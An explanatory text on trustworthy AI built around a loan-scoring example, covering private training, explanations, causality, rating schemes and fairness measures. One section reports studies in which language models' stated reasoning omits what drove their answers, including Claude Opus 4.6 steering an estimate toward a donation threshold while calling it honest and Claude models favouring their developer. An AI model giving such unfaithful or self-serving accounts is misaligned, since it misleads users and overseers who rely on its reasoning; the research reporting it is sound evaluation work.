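Noise distorts statistics about small groups more than those about large ones. An average error of 10 hardly matters for a city with 5,000 late payers, but it makes the village's figure of 41 unreliable. A similar problem can arise when developers train a model with differentially private stochastic gradient descent, the most common private training method for neural networks. Training makes many small corrections to the model, each based on a batch of records. The private version limits how much each record can contribute to a correction (called clipping) and adds noise to the total.

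Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed the effect with handwritten digits. They cut the training examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. An ordinary model recognised 97 per cent of the 8s and 99 per cent of the 2s. A private model with an ε of about 6 recognised 98 per cent of the 2s but only 77 per cent of the 8s.

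A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the model depended heavily on each one. The 8s also required larger corrections than the common digits, and clipping reduced those corrections the most. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on 8s to 93 per cent, and combining it with noise caused the much larger loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar losses for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English.

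Later research found that a group's size only partly explains its loss of accuracy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that the minority did not always lose more accuracy, and suggests that the complexity of each group's data also matters. Privacy protection can also be unequal. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) reports that groups with lower accuracy generally had weaker privacy guarantees. In a collection of small photographs, cats had the lowest accuracy and cars the highest, and the average ε was 44.2 per cent higher for cats than for cars.

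Berrada and colleagues had more encouraging results when they took models already trained on public images and trained them privately on chest X-rays, with an ε of 8. On one dataset the AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks patients with a condition above those without it, was 89.24 per cent, compared with 89.97 per cent without private training. On a second X-ray dataset, the differences between age, sex and race groups were not systematically larger than in ordinary models. However, an ε of 8 is a fairly weak guarantee, and a lender may have no public data from which a model could learn most of its task.

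Developers can also try to keep privacy from widening the accuracy gap between groups by choosing training settings specifically for the private model. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* on six datasets with an ε of 5. Without such tuning, privacy widened the gap on four of the six. Tuning reduced the gap on three datasets but removed the effect of privacy on only one, and it can itself leak information about the data. The result also depended on the metric. On an employment dataset, the gap in AUC grew significantly, but the gap in accuracy did not.

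*Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (Nichani, Hsu et al., 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for these mixed findings. It proves that, for simple bell-shaped data, adding noise directly to the inputs can widen the gap between two groups, leave it about the same or narrow it, depending on how the data are distributed. In the paper's model, noise never makes either group easier to classify, so the gap narrows only because the better-served group loses more. The paper also finds cases where noise gives a smaller gap at the same overall accuracy. Still, a lender should check whether any group benefited before calling the result fairer.

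### Four kinds of transparency

*Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2022) separates transparency from explainability, as NIST does. Dividing the subject further helps because different people need different information.

| Kind | In the loan case | What someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A description of the training data, the intended use and the error rates | Whether the description is complete and matches the system |
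| Traceability | A record of the inputs, model version and score for each decision | How many past decisions an auditor can reproduce |
| Explanation of a single decision | A statement that missed payments lowered the score most | Whether changing that input changes the score |
| Interpretability of the internals | A points table that a clerk can add up by hand | Whether a person can predict the score by following the model's steps |

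Documentation is mostly a governance element, because someone at the lender has to write and update it. Traceability needs both a logging function in the software and a rule for how long to keep the logs. European standards bodies are drafting standards on what to record. Traceability is useful even when nobody understands the model. For example, an auditor can establish that the lender used an outdated model on 3 May without knowing why that model gave a particular score.

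Interpretability is the hardest of the four to turn into a metric. A person can read a points table with ten rules, but not a neural network with billions of parameters. Researchers look for patterns of activity in such networks that correspond to concepts, then alter those patterns to see whether the output changes. This can provide evidence about particular concepts, but researchers have no generally accepted measure of how much of a network they understand.

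### Explaining one loan decision

Developers particularly want tools for explaining individual decisions. Baldassarre and colleagues surveyed 34 practitioners about ways of preventing problems. The most popular was a tool that explains a finished model, which 82 per cent rated positively.

Feature attribution divides responsibility for a model's output among its inputs. One widely used method relies on Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Each participant receives the average amount they add across all the orders in which the participants could join. When the method is used to explain a model, the inputs take the place of the participants.

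Suppose the model uses only debts and missed payments, the average loan score is 60, the cut-off is 50, and an applicant called Maria scores 40. To leave out an input, the software fills in values from other applicants and averages the scores. The average is 54 with only Maria's debts included and 52 with only her missed payments included.

- If her debts come first, they lower the score by 6 (from 60 to 54), and her missed payments then lower it by 14 (from 54 to 40).
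- If her missed payments come first, they lower it by 8, and her debts then lower it by 12.

The averages are 9 points for Maria's debts and 11 for her missed payments, which add up to the full difference of 20. Twelve inputs would require evaluating 4,096 combinations, and each additional input doubles that number, so the software usually estimates the values. Someone also has to choose the comparison group. Comparing Maria with approved applicants, for example, could change both figures.

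An explanation is faithful if it identifies what drove the output, which a convincing explanation may fail to do. Testers can check faithfulness by replacing the inputs the explanation ranks highest with typical values and seeing whether the score changes more than it does for lower-ranked inputs. Replacing Maria's missed payments raises her score by 14 and replacing her debts raises it by 12, so the ranking passes. Testers can also train a model that relies entirely on a known input, such as the postcode, and check whether the explanation method identifies that input.

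Replacement can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and a model's scores for them may reveal little about how it scores real people. Even a faithful attribution shows Maria only what affected her score. Telling her that she would have got the loan with lower debts is a counterfactual explanation, which involves a causal claim.

### Do language models state their real reasons?

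Many language models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A lender using such a model might file this text as the explanation for refusing a loan. To test whether the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

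When hints influenced the models in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length. Non-reasoning models may do worse, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such hints significantly more often.

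*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the hint test to 12 models whose parameters are publicly available, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer is much less likely to learn about the hint.

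These percentages depend heavily on who or what does the checking. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer:

- a keyword search classed 74.4 per cent of them as faithful;
- the same search, with a panel of three language models for the remaining cases, classed 82.6 per cent as faithful;
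- another language model, which judged whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer, classed 69.7 per cent as faithful.

The model Qwen3.5-27B came first under the panel method and seventh under the stricter judge. The stricter judge's question seems closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know, because a text can mention a fact without admitting that it mattered. Young doesn't claim that any method is the correct one, and warns against comparing figures from studies that used different methods.

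In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models pairs of loan applications that differed in one respect, and looked for differences that changed decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. In 2,500 invented applications that included a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often when finances were the same. Where the decision changed within a pair, the model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4 per cent of cases. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the refusal and as acceptable in the approval.

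Hint tests have become less informative because recent models often ignore the hints. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether models' own preferences influence their answers. In one task, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and adds that a good cause will receive a donation if the estimate is on one side of a threshold. Most of the models tested gave different estimates when the donation depended on the other side of the threshold.

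In one run, the donation required an estimate of no more than 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6's summarized reasoning began with 54 million and worked down to 36 million, repeatedly calling the estimates honest. Qwen models more often said openly that they were aiming for the good cause. In a more realistic task, Claude models gave a lower probability that the "AI bubble" would burst if the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, their developer, than in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias.

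Betley and colleagues acknowledge that many of the biases were small, that some of the tasks were artificial, and that they could examine only summaries of the reasoning for most commercial models. The reasoning can still be useful as a warning, since anyone who read the giraffe example would notice that it kept returning to the threshold. But a lender should not treat the absence of religion from a model's stated reasons as evidence that religion had no effect. Changing the religion on many applications and counting how many decisions change gives much better evidence.

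### What a model cannot disclose

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model's output would meet only part of the transparency principle. The EU guidelines, in the passage Baldassarre and colleagues quote, also call for explanations of the human decisions around a system, such as where to use it. Only the lender can explain why it uses a model for loans and what alternatives it considered. It also has to tell applicants that it uses a model, since otherwise they wouldn't know to ask for an explanation.

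Under the guidelines, an explanation should also be "timely and adapted to the expertise of the stakeholder concerned". Maria's Shapley values might satisfy an auditor but mean nothing to Maria. The lender can test whether applicants understand its letters, but the result depends on the applicants and the letters' wording as well as the model.

An explanation can also reveal too much about other people. Li and colleagues note that data privacy may interfere with explaining an output in detail. The lender could show Maria three similar customers who defaulted, which would be easy to understand, but she might recognise one of them as her neighbour. The lender then has to weigh its duty to explain the decision to Maria against its duty to protect her neighbour's privacy, and neither ε nor a faithfulness score can determine how to balance the two.

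## Why is causality sometimes counted as a technical element?

Causality, as a technical element, means using models that represent what causes what, not only what occurs together. It is missing from most official lists and appears mainly in research surveys, which treat it more as a way to achieve robustness, fairness and explanation than as a goal in itself. In *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023) take their list of trustworthy properties largely from TAILOR, an EU research project. Causality isn't on that list, but they present it as a tool for achieving the properties that are.

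The tool is attractive because most machine learning relies on correlations, which can mislead. Ganguly and colleagues cite the well-known example that countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head. Prosperity is probably a confounder here, meaning a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither affects the other.

### Models, interventions and counterfactuals

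A structural causal model consists of a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and an equation for each variable. The equation determines the variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. A very small model for the loan example has two equations:

- phone brand ← income and personal taste
- repayment ← income and luck

Causal relationships have a direction. A rise in income may lead someone to buy a better phone, but buying the phone doesn't raise their income.

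An intervention sets a variable from outside, replacing that variable's equation and leaving the others unchanged. Researchers write do(brand = expensive) for giving everyone the expensive phone, to distinguish it from observing who owns one. A counterfactual concerns how a case that has already happened would have turned out under different conditions, such as whether a borrower who defaulted would have repaid with a higher income.

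Suppose 700 of the lender's 1,000 applicants have high incomes and 300 have low incomes. Ninety per cent of the high earners would repay, compared with 30 per cent of the low earners, which gives the same 720 good payers as before. Ninety per cent of the high earners and 10 per cent of the low earners own the expensive phone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie describe a "ladder of causation" whose three levels correspond to different questions about these applicants.

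| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What share of people who own the phone would repay? | 87% |
| Doing | What share would repay if the lender gave everyone the phone? | 72% |
| Imagining | Would this low earner, who defaulted, have repaid with a high income? | Unknown without further assumptions |

### What happens when the phone goes on sale?

Verifying incomes takes time, but the lender's app can detect the phone brand automatically. The lender therefore compares two models. One approves everyone with a high income, and the other approves everyone with the expensive phone. Then the manufacturer offers a large discount, and the share of low earners who own the phone rises from 10 to 80 per cent.

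| Model | Approved | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, before the discount | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| Income, after the discount | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| Brand, before the discount | 660 | 84 | 13% |
| Brand, after the discount | 870 | 231 | 27% |

The brand model fails because it depended on how people come to own the phone, which the discount changed. The income model works as well as before because the discount did not change how income affects repayment. An ordinary accuracy test on last year's applicants would have shown only a modest difference between the two models.

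### Three uses of a causal model

**Predictions that stay valid.** Invariant prediction rests on the assumption that an outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, even if other things change. If this holds and the model includes all the direct causes, a predictor based on them has the smallest possible worst-case error:

θ_causal = the θ that minimises [ max over Q of E_Q[ L(y, f(x; θ)) ] ]

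Here f is the predictor, θ its adjustable numbers and L the penalty for a wrong answer. Q ranges over every environment that interventions on the inputs could create, including every possible phone discount. The formula resembles the one for accuracy under attack, except that the whole environment changes instead of a single input.

Developers who don't know the causes can look for inputs whose relation to the outcome is the same in several environments. The lender could compare its branches in different towns. But if phones cost the same in every town, their brand would look as stable as income.

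**Counterfactual fairness.** A model is counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would be the same had that person's sex, race or other sensitive attribute been different. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with fairness measures that rely on correlations alone. Changing one entry on a form is not enough to test counterfactual fairness, because the sensitive attribute may also affect other entries. If Maria had been a man, she might not have taken a career break, and her income might be higher. The experiment that changed only the religion in loan applications tested the direct effect of religion and could not detect an effect through income or address.

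Counterfactual fairness can conflict with robustness. If sex affects income, the income model is robust to the discount but not counterfactually fair. The lender could treat the path from sex through income to repayment as legitimate and block only the others. A causal graph shows the paths, but someone still has to decide which are fair. Researchers also disagree about whether sex counts as a cause, since nobody can simply set it to another value.

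Some explanations describe what would have changed the outcome. The lender can truthfully tell Maria that with typical debts, she would have scored 52 and got the loan. This claim is about the model, so anyone with access can check it by running the model again with typical debts. Advising Maria on what to do next also requires a causal model of her finances, because her score may not improve if she pays off her debts so fast that she misses other bills.

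If a lender's model uses phone brand to predict repayment, the lender could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a different phone would have changed the decision. But buying that phone would leave the applicant no more able to repay. A lender that wants to give useful advice therefore needs a model based on the causes of repayment.

### The Richens–Everitt theorem

Causal modelling would be more than an optional tool if no system could be robust without it. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agents include classifiers, which choose labels. An agent's regret is how far its average result falls short of the best achievable one. If regret stays low under a large enough set of changes to the environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's decisions alone.

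The proof finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a repaid loan earns £100 and a default costs £150, so lending is profitable when more than 60 per cent of applicants repay. The observer, who doesn't know how often high earners repay, asks what the agent would do if an intervention gave a share q of applicants a high income and made all the others default, and the agent couldn't tell which were which.

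1. At q = 60 per cent, the agent refuses everyone.
2. At q = 70 per cent, it approves everyone.
3. Further questions show that it switches at two-thirds, where lending must break even.
4. Two-thirds of the repayment rate of high earners is therefore 60 per cent, so that rate is 90 per cent.

Richens and Everitt repeat this kind of step for the causes of income, then for the causes of those causes, until they have covered everything that affects the payoff. Phone brand would not appear in the result, because it doesn't affect repayment.

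The theorem has several assumptions:

- The decision doesn't alter the environment that determines the payoff.
- The best policy depends on the environment. If lending were always profitable, an agent could approve everyone without knowing anything.
- Regret stays low under all "local" interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by raising every income by £1,000. The set covers every variable in the environment, including those the agent can't observe.
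- The agent receives information about what has changed.

The proof also excludes a few finely balanced environments. If the agent is good but not perfect, the reconstructed model has errors and may omit weak causal links. While regret is small, these errors grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

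A post on the forum LessWrong, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to discover changes through their senses. One of the theorem's authors replied that coping with an unannounced change is harder than coping with an announced one, so the theorem also covers agents that can cope with unannounced changes. The post's stronger objection is that the theorem concerns behaviour, and being able to reconstruct a causal model from an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent contains one as a separate part. An auditor therefore can't use the theorem to find a causal graph inside a neural network.

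Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a factory robot. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required low regret only on average over a set of test goals. Nayebi's version recovers the effects of the agent's actions, but not, in general, counterfactuals.

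The theorem describes what agents must know if they perform well under so many changes, and many current systems are not that robust. In tests for *stable-worldmodel* (2026), most of the systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions became much worse at planning after mild changes to their surroundings.

### Do causal predictors do better in practice?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained each model on data from some groups or places and tested it on another. For example, they trained a model to predict people's incomes using data from parts of the United States outside New England, then tested it on New England.

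The researchers classified the inputs using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. Of the 25 inputs for predicting diabetes, they classed four as clearly causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" inputs included obesity, which can contribute to diabetes but can also result from its treatment. They classed high blood pressure as "anti-causal", meaning that diabetes causes it.

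They trained about 42,000 models for the main results. In all 16 tasks, models with every available input were the most accurate, within the margin of error, both on familiar groups and on new ones. Other results were also unfavourable to the causal approach:

- Models with only the clearly causal inputs did little more than predict the more common outcome in seven tasks.
- The loss of accuracy on new groups was significantly smaller with all inputs than with causal inputs in seven tasks. Causal inputs had the smaller loss only for hospital deaths, where the model simply predicted the more common outcome.
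- Adding anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy on new groups in all five tasks that had them.
- Special training methods designed to find invariant relationships did no better than standard methods with the arguably causal inputs, in any of the eight tasks where the researchers could use them.

Nastl and Hardt checked whether misclassifying one input as causal or non-causal could explain the results, and found that it generally could not. The exception was predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill that the question tested improved accuracy on new groups. This exception doesn't support the causal approach either, because that skill is clearly a cause of success.

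### How both can be true

Richens and Everitt proved that a very robust agent must know how its environment works, whereas Nastl and Hardt tested the simpler rule of discarding every input that is not a cause. An agent that understood the phone market would use brand while brand was informative and stop relying on it after learning of the discount.

The size of the change also matters. Suppose the lender can't verify income. Income is the only cause of repayment that it could have recorded, so a model restricted to causes has no inputs and approves everyone. This is the right decision for 72 per cent of applicants. The brand model is right for 77 per cent before the discount, and remains ahead until more than 53 per cent of low earners own the phone. When 80 per cent own it, the model's accuracy is down to 69 per cent. A causal predictor protects against the worst case, but the differences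 between American regions may be far smaller than that. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal inputs did best only after a strong shift.

Another explanation is that the causal inputs in the tests were not stable. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three of the datasets with the largest gaps. Many inputs classed as causal, including race and place of birth in the income data, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most, while many non-causal inputs barely changed. Either the classification was wrong or unrecorded causes interfered. In invented data, the causal predictor did better than the predictor with all inputs when the non-causal relationship reversed between training and testing, but worse when it did not.

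This reply defends the theory better than its use in practice. Nastl and Hardt agree that their findings don't contradict the theory, but argue that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. If careful researchers can't identify stable causes in 16 ordinary datasets, a lender will probably struggle too. Causal effects may also vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt cite evidence that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but much less in California.

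A few known outcomes from the new setting can help a developer choose between models. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies linear models that each use a different set of possibly stable inputs. With n known outcomes, a developer can reliably benefit from the best model only if its error is lower than the others' by more than roughly 1/n, ignoring constants. Large shifts tend to produce large differences in error, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large. After a drastic discount, the lender could learn from a modest number of repaid and defaulted loans that it should drop brand as an input.

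### Can causality balance conflicting goals?

In 2025, Binkyte and colleagues argued more broadly that conflicts between fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and accuracy often arise because developers suppress correlations indiscriminately. A causal graph would let them be selective. For example, a developer could block an unfair path from race to a risk score and keep the legitimate ones, which would reduce accuracy less than removing everything associated with race. Developers could also add privacy noise where it hides sensitive facts without disrupting relationships that matter for fairness.

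Their successor paper, *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the argument by predicting whether simulated patients will have to return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects the prediction through laboratory results and insurance type, and the researchers treat the first as legitimate and the second as an unfair proxy. The records also contain misleading patterns introduced by the hospitals. A method that used the causal graph to choose its inputs performed best on fairness, privacy and explainability. Adding noise to every input reduced accuracy and still allowed an attacker to infer patients' insurance type.

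The simulation shows that the idea can work, but it was an easy test. The researchers chose the simulated world to make the conflicts clear, and the winning method had the correct causal graph. They also measured fairness by how little the prediction depended on insurance type, and privacy by how hard insurance type was to infer, so dropping that input was bound to help with both. A method with only partial causal knowledge, trained on several hospitals, did best at a hospital it had not seen before, which is more encouraging for practice.

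Binkyte and colleagues accept that some conflicts will remain. Strong privacy protection can still reduce a model's usefulness, and people may consider it unfair to use a fact about someone even if that fact affects the outcome.

### What data cannot confirm

The main objection to causal methods is that their graphs rest on assumptions that data can't confirm. A table of incomes and phone brands fits "income determines brand" and "brand determines income" equally well. The lender rejects the second because of what it knows about phones. With less familiar variables, such as debt and poor health, it may lack that knowledge, and the influence may run both ways.

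Algorithms that infer causes from data offer limited help. Nastl and Hardt tried three of them, and the one that found causes most often did so in only four of 14 tasks. In one task, it classed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, but the researchers regard it as a result of unemployment.

An experiment can settle some of these questions. The lender could persuade the manufacturer to offer discounts to randomly chosen people and see whether they repay more often. But even a perfect experiment leaves many counterfactuals open. Suppose it established that people repay 90 per cent of the time with a high income and 30 per cent with a low one. Two different populations would fit:

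- 30 per cent repay with either income, 60 per cent only with a high one, and 10 per cent never;
- 20 per cent repay with either income, 70 per cent only with a high one, and 10 per cent only with a low one.

If a low earner who defaulted had instead had a high income, the chance of repayment would have been 86 per cent in the first population and 100 per cent in the second. No experiment could rule out people who repay only with a low income, odd as that sounds, because nobody can observe the same loan at both incomes. Counterfactual fairness can depend on this kind of untestable assumption.

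Data can still prove a graph wrong. In the lender's graph, brand should not help predict repayment once income is known, so a clear difference in repayment between high earners with and without the phone would refute it. Causality is therefore arguably a technical element, since engineers can build a causal model and test parts of it. But no metric can establish that the whole graph is right, and a framework that required "causality" might encourage developers to draw merely plausible graphs. It would be better to require robustness to specified changes, which developers could achieve with or without a causal model, and to ask those who use a graph to publish it so that others can challenge its arrows.

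## How is a principle turned into something that can be checked?

Most frameworks don't provide a way to check whether a system follows their principles. Baldassarre and colleagues reviewed 138 frameworks and found that only 9.2 per cent provided tools. More than half supported developers only at the stage of deciding what a system should do. Of the practitioners they surveyed, 65 per cent addressed at least one principle when designing a system, but only 29 per cent did so when testing it.

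Rating schemes and assurance cases are both meant to turn a principle into something that can be checked. A rating scheme breaks a value down into questions with graded answers, while an assurance case is an argument from evidence to a claim about the system. Both usually rely on metrics that someone has to choose.

### From a value to an observation

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) sets out a rating scheme called VCIO, after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. The group's leaders were VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. For the value of transparency, one path through the four levels looks like this:

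- value: transparency, a general ethical concern;
- criterion: the developer discloses where the data came from, which is one condition for fulfilling the value;
- indicator: "Is the data's origin documented?", a question whose answer is a sign of whether the system meets the criterion;
- observables: graded answers to that question, from full logging of all data with version control, through logging by a supplier, down to no logging at all.

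An assessor starts at the bottom, by finding the answer that fits the system, and works up to a rating for the value, while the scheme's designer works down from the value. According to the group, designers can't deduce the criteria from the value or the indicators from the criteria, so people have to negotiate at every level.

The group illustrates this with a lake, an example from the philosopher Christoph Hubig. Everyone wants good water quality. People who drink from the lake want little phosphate in it, but people who fish there want more, because it supports the food chain. A chemist can measure the phosphate precisely, but someone must decide what the lake is for before anyone can judge whether the result is good or bad.

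The final label grades a system from A to G, like the energy label on a fridge, on six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. A system keeps the same grades wherever people use it. A separate matrix classifies each use by how much harm the system could do and how far people depend on its decisions. Its five classes range from uses that raise no ethical issues to uses where the decision should not be automated. A regulator could therefore accept a D for transparency when a system recommends clothes but demand an A when the same system recommends medicines.

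### How the ratings combine

A value may have a dozen or more indicators, but the label gives it only one letter. The AI Ethics Impact Group considers two ways of combining the indicators. Averaging lets a strong indicator make up for a weak one, as a good test makes up for a bad one in school marks. With minimum requirements, one weak indicator lowers the rating regardless of the others, just as too much phosphate lowers a water quality rating however little salt there is. The group recommends minimum requirements because it regards every indicator as necessary. For example, checking a model for bias achieves nothing if nobody then corrects the bias. But a company with one weak indicator gains nothing by improving the others, so the group suggests adding a plus sign for extra effort.

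VDE's later specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), uses averaging instead. Each letter has a score, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. The assessor averages the indicator scores to get a score for each criterion, then averages the criterion scores to get a score for the value, rounding to a whole number each time. Some indicators, but no criteria, are "anchors". A G on a negative anchor gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on a positive anchor gives it an A.

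The specification rates fairness by averaging three criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. Suppose a lender has never defined or measured fairness, so it gets a G for development. It gets an A for each of the other two because it monitors its suppliers' working conditions, runs its computers on renewable energy and recycles its old hardware. With A counted as 0 and G as 6, the average is 2, so the lender's label shows a C for fairness, whereas it would show a G if the worst criterion decided the rating.

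An A for development would not guarantee that the model treats people fairly. One indicator covers whether the developer has committed to a definition of fairness, and the best answer requires that it worked with the affected groups and published the result. Another covers whether it has metrics to track fairness. Neither sets a limit that the metrics must meet. A lender could get an A for its metrics even if they showed that its model refuses half of the good payers in group B.

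Zhu and colleagues would class these as checks on the process rather than the product. The AI Ethics Impact Group had warned that relying only on process may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. The specification is still defensible, because it covers products of every kind and a fixed numerical limit would have imposed one definition of fairness on all of them.

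In November 2024 the standards arm of IEEE, an international association of engineers, announced a joint specification for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems that drew partly on VDE's specification (IEEE Standards Association, 2024).

### Four fairness measures for one loan model

In the running example, 480 of the 600 applicants in group A would repay, and 240 of the 400 in group B would. Suppose that in both groups the lender's model approves 90 per cent of the people who would repay and 30 per cent of those who would default. It then approves 432 people who would repay and 36 who would default in group A, and 216 who would repay and 48 who would default in group B.

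| Measure | Group A | Group B | What researchers call equality on this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants approved | 78% | 66% | Demographic parity |
| Share of good payers approved | 90% | 90% | Equality of opportunity |
| Share of defaulters approved | 30% | 30% | Equalised odds, if the row above is also equal |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 92.3% | 81.8% | Predictive parity |

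Three people can calculate correctly from the same 1,000 decisions and judge the model differently. The lender can advertise that good payers have the same chance of approval in both groups. A critic can reply that group B gets fewer loans per head. A debt adviser might point out that an approved borrower in group B is more than twice as likely to default (18.2 per cent against 7.7 per cent), so in this respect the model is too generous to group B.

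A better model wouldn't end the disagreement. Let r be the share of a group who would repay, t the share of good payers the model approves, and f the share of defaulters it approves. Then

approval rate = r × t + (1 − r) × f

odds that an approved applicant repays = [r / (1 − r)] × [t / f]

In both groups, t / f is 3. In group A, r / (1 − r) is 4, so the odds are 12 to 1, a probability of 92.3 per cent. In group B, r / (1 − r) is 1.5, so the odds are 4.5 to 1, a probability of 81.8 per cent.

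Suppose the lender insists on the same t and f for both groups. The odds of repayment will then differ whenever r differs, unless f is zero and the model never approves a defaulter. The approval rates will differ by

(r_A − r_B) × (t − f)

which is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points. This difference disappears only if t equals f, meaning that the model approves defaulters as readily as good payers. The lender could achieve that by drawing lots, but then 80 per cent of approved applicants would repay in group A and 60 per cent in group B. Only a lender that approved nobody would meet both conditions, and it would have no approved applicants to compare.

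*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about three fairness conditions. A given score should mean the same probability of repayment in every group, people who repay should have the same average score in every group, and people who default should too. No score can meet all three conditions unless the groups have the same repayment rate or the score predicts perfectly.

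Some schemes overlook conflicts between fairness criteria. In the AI Ethics Impact Group's table for justice, the best answer to the question about bias in the training data is that the developer ensures demographic parity, equality of odds and equality of opportunity. If repayment rates differ between groups, a lender can satisfy all three only by ignoring whether people will repay, so a useful loan model could never get the best answer.

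### Choosing between the measures

The lender could change the model to equalise a different measure, but some applicants would lose by it.

To raise group B's approval rate to 78 per cent, the lender would have to make 48 more loans. The model has refused only 24 good payers in group B, so at least 24 of the new loans would go to people who default. To make approved applicants in both groups equally likely to repay, the lender could use a stricter cut-off for group B. If this approved 144 good payers and 12 defaulters, the share who repay would rise to 92.3 per cent, but only 60 per cent of good payers in group B would get a loan, compared with 90 per cent in group A.

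The best choice depends on facts about lending as well as on values. If refusal is the worst outcome for an applicant, the case for giving all good payers the same chance of a loan is strong. If people who default lose their homes, the higher default rate among group B's borrowers matters more. And if group B defaults more often because lenders have always charged it higher interest, treating "good payers" equally preserves an old injustice. That is an argument for equal approval rates or, perhaps better, for cheaper loans.

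Further analysis of the 1,000 decisions can't show how to rank these considerations, so the choice is one of principle. Counterfactual fairness is another option, but it requires a causal model that people may dispute.

### What gets lost between a concept and a number

Choosing a measure is only one of the steps at which a principle can lose part of its meaning. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) describes these steps with ideas from the social sciences, where researchers have long tried to measure things they can't observe directly. They can't observe socioeconomic status, for example, so they infer it from something like income. This involves assumptions that can fail, since income can understate the status of a retired person with a large house and a small pension.

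A poorly chosen measure can do serious harm. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a system that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for their health needs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the system underestimated Black patients' needs. It predicted costs reasonably well, so testing its accuracy on costs would not have revealed the problem.

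In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) divide the process into four levels, adapting a scheme from political science. A background concept is the range of meanings people attach to a word such as "fairness". A systematised concept is one explicit definition. An instrument is the procedure for measuring that concept, such as a test set or a questionnaire. Measurements are the results. The table applies these levels to the lender.

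| Step | What the lender does | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| From concept to systematised concept | Defines fairness as the same chance of approval for everyone who would repay | The right to appeal; the harm to people who default |
| From systematised concept to instrument | Compares approval rates among applicants who later repaid a loan, either to this lender or to another | Good payers whom every lender refused |
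| From instrument to measurement | Runs the comparison on last year's records | Accuracy, through chance and errors in the records |

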